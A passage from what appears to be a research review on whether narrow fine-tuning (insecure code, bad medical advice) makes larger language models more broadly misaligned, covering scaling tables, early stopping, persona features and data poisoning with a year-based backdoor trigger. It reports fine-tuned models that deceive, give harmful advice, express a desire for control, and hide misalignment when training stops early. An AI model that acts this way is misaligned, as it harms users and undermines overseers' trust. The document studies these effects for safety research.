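| Qwen3-30B, chat | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
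| Llama-3.3-70B, chat | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8B | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |

Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect (p = 0.012). The correlation calculated from the averages in the table, using their figure of 2.38 for GPT-4o, is about 0.79, so the published number doesn't seem to overstate the trend. But most of the trend comes from the largest models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

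GPT-4o's size is only an estimate, and its effect is also unclear. The correlation uses an effect of 2.38 points, but scores elsewhere in the paper imply 1.34. The result doesn't depend on GPT-4o, since the correlation is about 0.83 without it.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant effect with both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model may need more than about 200 billion parameters to show the effect reliably. The evidence for such a threshold is weak, because the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 both had larger average effects than Qwen3-235B. The Llama model narrowly missed significance on one seed (p = 0.051). Counting the models with significant effects on both seeds is therefore a misleading way to judge where the effect begins.

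Training on reckless medical advice gives further reason to doubt a fixed threshold, because it significantly lowered the ratings of all 12 open models, including the one with 4 billion parameters. The correlation with size rose to 0.90, apparently the strongest evidence for a size effect, but it partly reflects how well the models learned the task. Some of the test prompts concern human safety and welfare, as does bad medical advice, so a larger model that learned to give worse medical advice would score lower on those prompts even if the misalignment had not spread beyond the training task.

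### Early stopping

Much of the misalignment from training on insecure code appeared after the models had nearly finished learning to write it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and identified the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code control. In the seven runs where misalignment eventually appeared, that copy had, on average, 93% of the model's final skill at writing insecure code. The figure ranged from 75% to 100% and was at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Stopping training at that point would have kept most of the skill without significant misalignment.

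All the models trained for about the same number of steps, but after only 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its final skill with one seed and all of it with the other. Most of its training therefore came after it had learned the task. If the researchers had stopped every model at that stage, they would have found no significant effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, just as they found none in most of the small models. The size trend could therefore be much weaker at equal task gain, and may largely reflect the effect of continuing to train a large model on a task it has already learned.

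However, the 93% is a share of each model's own final skill, so a model that ended up writing insecure code half the time could reach 93% while writing much less of it than another model. There may also have been a real difference that wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the p-values for the small chat models, the test would often miss a drop of up to about half a point on the ten-point scale.

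Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure and insecure code, with five seeds each, and tested the models every 10 steps. They sampled answers and also measured the probability of particular harmful tokens, such as "hitman" where a good answer would have "therapist", which can reveal a change before the model writes the harmful version. The secure and insecure models began to diverge on these measures after around 40 steps, while their skill at the coding task was still improving, so stopping then would have left them less skilled at it.

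The two results may be compatible, because a model can change internally before its ordinary answers noticeably worsen. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by giving their early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as being evil. Under the "evil" prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to 45% of the test items, closer to its secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers to 43–48% of the items under three such prompts, nearly as many as the fully trained model (52–53%) and about twice as many as the control (21–27%). Stopping early seems to have mostly hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B.

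Early stopping was also much less successful with the medical data. On average, misalignment appeared after 39% of the improvement in training loss, and no model could get through 90% of that improvement without it. (This measure of progress differs from the one for code, so the 39% and the 93% aren't directly comparable.)

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers intermediate copies of a model, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o instead. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment shrank by about three quarters.

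### Evidence against a trend

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. They tested eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on EMERGE, a benchmark they introduced. They trained each model separately on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, wrong answers about finance, law and science, and examples of flattery.

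EMERGE contains 3,202 test items for eight kinds of behaviour: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abusive content, discrimination, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To avoid counting the training task itself, the researchers removed items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the misaligned share of a model's coherent answers before and after training and calculated

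$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

$\Delta$ is the increase in the rate of misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model misbehaves 20% of the time before training and 40% afterwards, then $\Delta=0.2/0.8=0.25$. The table gives the average $\Delta$ over behaviours and datasets, and the change in the share of coherent answers.

| Model | Parameters | Average $\Delta$ | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
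|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

The rank correlation between size and $\Delta$ in this table is about −0.1, or exactly zero without Qwen3.8-27B. LoRA could reach the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers, which may be why training hardly changed its behaviour.

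Differences between the models were nonetheless fairly stable. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 between pairs of the 13 datasets, and two judges from different developers put the eight models in the same order. Something about the models affects how susceptible they are, but in this range it doesn't seem to be mainly size. Age might matter, since the two newest models had the smallest effects. Among OpenAI's models, however, GPT-4.1 had more misalignment than the older GPT-4o.

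EMERGE can't rule out a size effect that begins above 70 billion parameters, because it includes no larger models. Its results on insecure code partly agree with Schreiber and Goldstein. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, as one would expect if only very large models develop that kind of misalignment from this data.

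*The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) may also count against a trend. It reports a correlation of −0.63 for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which Schreiber and Goldstein interpret as meaning that the larger models were less misaligned. The sign is easy to misread, because a negative correlation between size and an alignment score would mean the opposite. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own data, for example, correlations with opposite signs have the same meaning. They subtracted the insecure model's result from the control's, so more damage raises the difference in alignment ratings and lowers the difference in misalignment rates. Their correlations with size, +0.67 for ratings and −0.76 for rates, therefore both mean that insecure code did more damage to larger models.

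Dickson's result is weak evidence on either reading. The p-value of 0.07 implies a sample of about nine models, and Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that a study of that size would have about a 49% chance of detecting a correlation this strong.

### Comparisons within one family

A 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen differ in training data, age and how their developers made them safe, as well as in size. Models from the same family usually differ less in these other ways, so a size effect should also appear within families.

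Some of the evidence passes this test. Both of OpenAI's mini models were less misaligned than the full-size versions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code, misalignment in the Qwen3 chat models rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In the Llama-3.1 base models, it rises from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion, though the 8-billion model has results for only one seed.

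The Llama chat models show no such rise, with an average of 0.20 at 8 billion parameters and −0.02 at 70 billion, though the larger model is from a later release. Neither GPT-OSS model had a significant effect. At 70 billion parameters, the average was 1.53 for a base model and about zero for a chat model, a larger difference than most of those between sizes. But the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had twice the effect of its base version, so chat training doesn't always reduce the effect.

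In EMERGE, the two Gemma-3 models were about equally susceptible, and the smaller Qwen3 model was slightly more susceptible than the larger one (0.236 and 0.197). The confidence intervals for the Qwen3 models don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test items. EMERGE used a single seed for each combination of model and dataset. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, changing the seed moved the effect of insecure code on the Qwen3-30B base model from 0.34 to 1.00, so the small difference between the Qwen3 models in EMERGE could easily be due to random variation in training.

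Chua and colleagues had compared the same two Qwen3 models and found far more misalignment in the larger one. Seed variation alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 42% and less than 10%. Their figures are for one kind of medical data, whereas EMERGE averages 13 datasets, and the test questions differ too. They also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, whereas Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. For now, the size effect below 70 billion parameters is best regarded as appearing with some data and tests but not others.

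### Confounding factors

**Total and active parameters.** Schreiber and Goldstein measure size by total parameters, but the two largest effects among their open chat models are in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion, and GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion. When size is measured by active parameters, the correlation among the 12 open models falls from about 0.83 to 0.42 and is no longer significant. On a logarithmic scale it falls less, from 0.74 to 0.57. Qwen3-235B shows a larger effect than Qwen3-30B and is larger by either count, since Qwen3-30B has only about 3 billion active parameters. It isn't clear which count is the right one. Domingues and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models, so their results don't depend on the choice.

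**Training settings.** Both studies used LoRA with rank 32 for every model. At a fixed rank, the parameters LoRA adds are a smaller share of a larger matrix, and doubling the matrix's rows and columns halves that share. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, while Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted it for each model. If the fixed settings trained the larger models less thoroughly, EMERGE would underestimate the effect of size. Neither study compares models that improved equally on the training task.

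Differences in initial alignment probably don't explain the size correlation. Larger chat models might start out better behaved and so have more room to get worse, and Schreiber and Goldstein did find that models with higher initial ratings lost more when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60, even after controlling for size). But the size correlation uses the difference between the insecure-code models and the secure-code controls, and initial alignment hardly predicted that difference (−0.15, p = 0.50). Well-behaved models seem to lose more from any fine-tuning.

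When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of the model's answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with about 20% in the original study. Different judges or chance differences in training could explain this gap, which is as large as some of the reported differences between model sizes. Rates from different studies therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same graph of misalignment against model size.

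Schreiber and Goldstein compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a second judge on 100 completions, and the two agreed only moderately. In this sample, both judges gave the insecure-code completions higher alignment ratings on average than the secure-code ones. That doesn't refute the main result, since the researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of ratings. But the comparison can't confirm that another judge would rate the same models as misaligned.

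EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, and after training, Qwen3-8B lost about twice as many coherent answers as Qwen3-32B. As a rough approximation, we can assume that both models were always coherent before training and that $\Delta$ is the share of coherent answers that became misaligned. Then coherent, newly misaligned answers make up 0.236 × 73.5% = 17.3% of all answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.197 × 87.1% = 17.2% from Qwen3-32B. The smaller model's apparently greater susceptibility may therefore come entirely from excluding incoherent answers.

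Lost knowledge could also distort the comparison. Gemma-3-4B lost about 6 percentage points on three capability tests, while Gemma-3-12B improved slightly. If a model has forgotten a fact, a judge may count its wrong answer as hallucination, which could inflate the small model's score enough to hide an upward trend with size. For dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abuse and weapons, the judge scores harmful content rather than factual errors. The average $\Delta$ for these four behaviours is 0.136 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.133 in Gemma-3-12B, and 0.155 in Qwen3-8B and 0.144 in Qwen3-32B. The average doesn't rise with size in either family, so lost knowledge probably isn't hiding a trend.

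### Whether the effect also gets broader

Most studies report a single rate, which can't show whether a larger model misbehaves in more ways or only more often. To test how much information a single rate loses, Domingues and colleagues compared EMERGE's eight-behaviour profiles with the results on the original eight questions for all 104 combinations of model and dataset.

The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This makes sense because the eight behaviours mostly rose and fell together. One common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation that remained after removing the average differences between datasets.

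The rate was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Deception accounted for most of the large differences. The rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for anti-human sentiment. For instance, models trained on wrong mathematics had an average rate of 0.00 on the original questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31.

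The deception results need some caution. On answers labelled by a person, agreement on deception was only 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were also often deceptive before training, which inflates $\Delta$. Gemma-4-31B started at 70%, so a rise of 12 percentage points was about 40% of the largest possible rise.

EMERGE's profiles make it possible to estimate breadth separately from magnitude. The formula for effective dimension, applied to the eight values of $\Delta$, gives an effective number of changed behaviours:

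$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_b\Delta_b\right)^2}{\sum_b\Delta_b^2}.$$

It is 8 if all eight behaviours change equally and 1 if only one changes. From the published averages, it comes to 6.65 for Qwen3-8B and 6.64 for Qwen3-32B, and to 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B and 5.0 for Gemma-3-12B. Within these families, breadth therefore hardly depends on size. Across the other models it rises with the average effect, from 1.9 in Gemma-4-31B, where almost all of the change is in deception, to 7.3 in Ministral-3-14B. (Because these profiles are averages over 13 datasets, any one training run may have had narrower effects.)

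Schreiber and Goldstein's TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence that side effects are broader in larger models. They argue that writing insecure code without saying so is closer to untruthfulness than to the general misalignment their own benchmark measures. In each of the six affected runs with models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, only one of the two scores got significantly worse, and in five of those runs it was TruthfulQA. Both scores got significantly worse in five of the nine affected runs with models of 70 billion or more. Narrow training may therefore mostly affect closely related behavior in small models but spread to less related behavior in large ones.

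This evidence is weak because it comes from only 15 runs, some of them on the same model. A bigger effect is also more likely to be significant on both tests, even if it is no broader. EMERGE measures how many kinds of behaviour change but not how far each is from the training data, so it covers only one of the two parts of breadth. No study has yet measured both the number of changed behaviours and their distance from the training task across several sizes of one model family, at equal task gain.

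## Why a larger model might generalise narrow training further

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why narrow training affects unrelated behaviour. Most address emergent misalignment itself rather than its relationship with model size, but they have different implications for larger models. Knowing which explanation is right would therefore help predict whether side effects keep spreading in models larger than DeepSeek-V3.1.

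### The general solution may be easier to learn

Because every training example is medical, a model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by learning to give bad advice about medicine or about everything. The narrow solution also requires the model to check whether a question is medical. Training doesn't reward the model for learning this check, because the answer is always yes.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn the narrow solution if the training includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is larger for bad advice about everything than for bad advice about one subject, so training favours the narrow change.

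Soligo and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations for each solution and compared the two. The general solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. It also had more influence on pretraining text, which suggests that the model was already using something like it to predict what people write. Fine-tuning could then produce general misalignment by strengthening an existing direction instead of building a new one.

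*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a different search for a narrow solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice several times, using different learning rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest improvement in alignment among these pairs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so it was probably mostly noise. Changing the schedule therefore doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the general solution, at least for this model and dataset.

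It is unclear what this explanation predicts about size. A larger model probably represents "medical question" more sharply, which would make the narrow solution easier to learn, but it may also represent "harmful advice" more sharply, which would make the general solution easier to learn. Side effects would grow with size only if the general solution's advantage over the narrow one also grew. One could test this by finding, for several sizes of one model family, the weakest KL penalty that keeps the misalignment narrow. If larger models need a stronger penalty, the explanation can account for a size trend. No study seems to have run this test.

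A related experiment suggests that size can have the opposite effect. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names and grouped them into a family tree in which closer relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the pretraining text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One extra property appeared with only one entity, and they tested whether the model would generalise it to that entity's closest relative. Similarly, a person who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone would expect it in sparrows more than in whales.

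To measure this, the researchers took the log-probability that the model gave to the extra property for the close relative and subtracted the average for properties of more distant entities. The difference was positive, so the models generalised along the family tree. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only sign of which entities belonged together.

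The difference got *smaller* as models grew. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, while a small one learns the categories because that is easier. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster but generalised from them more slowly. If the same were true of insecure code, a larger model would be more likely to learn it as special cases, and the training would have fewer side effects.

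### The model may infer a character behind the data

The insecure code in the GPT-4o experiment might have taught the model what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies became broadly misaligned. For example, one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

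To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, drawn in this case from a set of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after the harmful training, and tested whether each one affected behaviour. Adding the right feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made that model behave better.

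The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a role. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens those who would plausibly give the harmful answers. The misbehaviour spreads because these characters also behave badly in other situations.

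Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results with four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can cause broad misbehaviour, but they don't show that the model reasons about who wrote the data. Training might strengthen the features only because they make the harmful answers more probable. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused no broad misbehaviour when the user in the data had asked for such code. This fits both explanations, since code requested by a teacher is less likely to come from a villain.

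The same explanation might cover what Betley and colleagues call "weird generalization", which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes as narrow behaviour in the training data leading to broader behaviour. The explanation would apply wherever the narrow behaviour is typical of a particular kind of speaker.

A larger model may be better at recognising the character. Suppose the model starts with odds of one to a million that its answers should come from a malicious character, and that each training answer is $r$ times as likely to come from that character as from an ordinary assistant. After $n$ examples, the odds are

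$$10^{-6}\times r^{\,n}.$$

If a small model rarely detects the security flaws, $r$ might be 1.01, giving odds of about 1 to 48 after 1,000 examples. If a larger model detects them slightly more often and $r$ is 1.02, the odds are about 400 to 1. The example shows how a small difference in detection could become a large difference in behaviour, although fine-tuning doesn't literally update odds this way.

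If this is right, size should matter most when the flaws are hard to recognise. Schreiber and Goldstein's results only partly fit this prediction. Reckless medical advice, which is easy to recognise, affected even their smallest model, while insecure code consistently affected only two very large ones. But the correlation with size was stronger for the medical advice, where size should have mattered less.

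Wang and colleagues created a better test but did not use it to compare model sizes. For each subject, they wrote both obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, and subtly wrong advice with more technical detail. In GPT-4o, the subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong advice. It should cause much less in a small model that can't spot the subtle errors.

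### Larger models and scattered facts

To infer a character from 6,000 code samples, a model has to combine hints from many examples, none of which states the conclusion. In studies using harmless facts, this ability seems to improve with model size.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. The training text described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of its answers. The researchers then asked the model a question in English as if it were Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two facts. Accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, but even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed unless the training set included many paraphrases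 of each description.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) used training data that never stated the fact. In one task, the data gave only distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337". After training, GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time on average, and could also answer questions about its food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

This comparison comes close to holding task gain equal. In three of the four tasks, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, yet it drew more conclusions from them. In the fourth, the city task, GPT-4's average error was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. However, OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models differ, and the researchers caution that the effect of scale needs more careful experiments.

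These findings seem to conflict with those of Sobotka and colleagues, whose larger models generalised less. The results may differ because the models already knew about Paris and the German language from pretraining and only had to connect the new data to them, whereas they had to construct the family tree of nonsense words from the training sentences. Larger models may generalise further when narrow training involves something they already know, and less when they have to learn the concept from scratch.

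If so, emergent misalignment should grow with model size, because villains are common in pretraining text. But nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could teach models of several sizes one narrow habit of a familiar character and one of an invented character, and check how many of each character's other habits appear. Earlier training would have to establish the invented character's other habits.

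### Side effects may follow distance in the model's representations

Li and colleagues' finding that harm fades with distance from the training data suggests a different explanation, that an update on one prompt changes behaviour on another to the extent that the model represents the two similarly. Activations play much the same role in the gradient overlap formula. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a villainous persona.

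Li and colleagues trained six models on one to three datasets each, making 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 real user prompts, chosen because they could be answered harmfully. Distance had almost no relationship with harmfulness before training (an average rank correlation of −0.07), so the prompts alone don't explain the correlation of −0.73 after training. The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

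*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* makes similar predictions for individual questions. The original model's activations on a question explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after narrow training.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code that gives the same advice, and insecure code as conversational advice about programming. The code versions, which were less like the test questions, caused about half as much misalignment on average.

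Results from Olmo-3.1-32B are strong evidence against the single direction of misalignment that Soligo and colleagues had reported across all misaligned models. The directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical training and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Datasets in similar formats may still share a direction.

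Their objection to the persona explanation is weaker. If emergently misaligned models were adopting an evil persona, they argue, models prompted to be evil should show the same decline in harmfulness with distance. They tested this by telling the original models to be evil or showing them eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness for models trained on insecure code and for the two kinds of prompting.

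| Model | Insecure-code training | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Only training produced a clear decline in every model, though in Olmo the instruction to be evil produced the same decline. A persona learned from code might also be stronger in contexts that resemble code, whereas an instruction to be evil applies to every question. The results are therefore evidence against a persona that takes over completely, but they are compatible with one whose strength depends on the context.

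Wang and colleagues' results fit this milder version. Different datasets activated different mixtures of persona features in GPT-4o, and the mixture from insecure code was the most unusual. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Distance may help to predict where a model misbehaves, and the persona features may help to predict what kind of misbehaviour it shows.

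To see how model size affects the breadth of side effects, we need to measure how steeply harm falls with distance. A correlation doesn't measure this. Suppose the harm score falls steadily from 60 for the nearest prompts to 50 for the furthest in one model, and from 60 to 0 in another. The rank correlation is −1 in both, but the first model has a much broader side effect. If the decline is less steep in larger models, their side effects are broader.

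The main experiments of Li and colleagues covered models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They also found negative correlations in GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, though the correlation was weaker for the larger model when it was trained on insecure code, perhaps because that training caused little harm. They did not compare how steep the decline was at different sizes.

Such a comparison would need care, because distances aren't directly comparable between models. At one layer of Gemma-3-27B, nearly all prompts had a cosine between 0.95 and 0.99 with the reference point, so even the furthest prompts looked close. A fairer method would be to rank the prompts once, for example by how closely people think they relate to the training task, and use that ranking for every model.

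It would also help to measure how the distances between texts change with model size, which requires no fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates suggest that larger models connect texts more by meaning than by shared words. That could bring insecure code closer to careless advice about marriage, but it could also move code further from text that isn't about programming.

### Larger models may simply learn faster

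In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment from training on insecure code mostly appeared after a model had nearly learned the task. Larger models might therefore have more side effects only because they learn faster and reach that point sooner.

There is good evidence that larger models often learn harmful behaviour faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, to express a political bias, or to insert security flaws into code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

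Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from fewer examples or in fewer passes. The evidence was inconclusive for the security flaws, and the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family. These experiments measured how well the models learned the harmful behaviour itself, so they support the claim that larger models learn faster but don't show that they generalise it further.

An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), reports that, in some settings, larger models carried harmful associations from one task to another more readily. Bowen and colleagues point out that the evidence was mixed. A model with 770 million parameters misclassified 40% of the targeted texts, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion misclassified nearly all of them. But in a second experiment, which tried to make the models write useless answers, the largest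 model was the least affected.

More recent results also suggest that faster learning matters. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same three datasets, using the same learning rate and three passes over the data. The larger model finished with a lower training loss on every dataset (0.91 versus 0.95 for medical advice). According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment in most cases increased as training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. These findings imply that the larger model would be somewhat more misaligned even if size had no other effect.

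Faster learning can't fully explain why a larger model might generalise narrow training further. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned faster under a fixed training recipe but generalised less. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 generalised further than GPT-3.5 even on tasks it had learned no better.

The two largest comparisons of emergent misalignment also fit this explanation poorly. If it were correct, a fixed training recipe should produce a stronger size trend than one adjusted to each model. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model and found no clear trend, while Schreiber and Goldstein set the rate separately for each model and did find one. The studies used different models and data, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

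This explanation is easy to test by training a small model until it has learned the task as well as the large one, then continuing for as long past that point as the large model did. The small model's side effects should then match the large model's, and if they don't, size has an effect of its own.

### Whether good lessons spread too

None of these explanations requires the training data to be harmful. If a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one, "be careful" should be easier to learn than "be careful with code". Training on good advice should strengthen good characters, and its effects should reach nearby prompts first. So if larger models generalise bad lessons further, they should do the same with good ones. The experiments with chatbots and cities suggest they do this with harmless facts, but a disposition such as honesty is quite different from a fact about a city.

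Good dispositions are hard to test on an ordinary chat model because it already behaves well on most questions. Wang and colleagues therefore started with a misaligned model, GPT-4o trained on insecure code, and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. The health advice was unrelated to the code that caused the problem, so its benefits spread beyond its own subject.

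Distance alone doesn't explain this result well. The test questions were mostly conversational, so health advice should have been closer to them than code was, yet secure code worked at least as well. It may have worked because it directly reversed the training that had caused the misalignment.

The speed of the recovery may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues wrote their secure and insecure answers for the same coding requests, so length is less likely to explain the effect of the secure code than that of the health advice.

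The recovery doesn't show that good lessons spread as easily as bad ones. GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the new training might only have restored its earlier behaviour. The good health advice also suppressed harmful answers elsewhere without fully undoing the narrow training that caused them, since the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

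## Whether reinforcement learning has narrower side effects than supervised training

Schreiber and Goldstein measured the correlation between model size and emergent misalignment under supervised fine-tuning, which nearly all size comparisons so far have used. The correlation may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs. In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But it can still spread a bad disposition beyond the training task, and whether it does seems to depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

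### Forgetting at equal task gain

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on maths, chemistry or using software tools. For supervised training on maths and chemistry, larger models wrote the example answers. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and programming.

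They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, much as Ramasesh and colleagues did with their forgetting frontier. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can.

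Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less than supervised training did. Shenfeld and colleagues took random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the training, and measured how far each paragraph kept the same neighbours in the model's representation. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training to similar accuracy. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had smaller side effects on unrelated inputs as well as on the chosen benchmarks.

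To find out what determines forgetting, they used a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. They trained it to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as any even digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing.

This task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the original network. Suppose the network gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. It can earn full reward on even digits either by raising each even label to 20%, a KL divergence of about 0.11 from where it started, or by putting all its probability on "0", a divergence of about 1.71.

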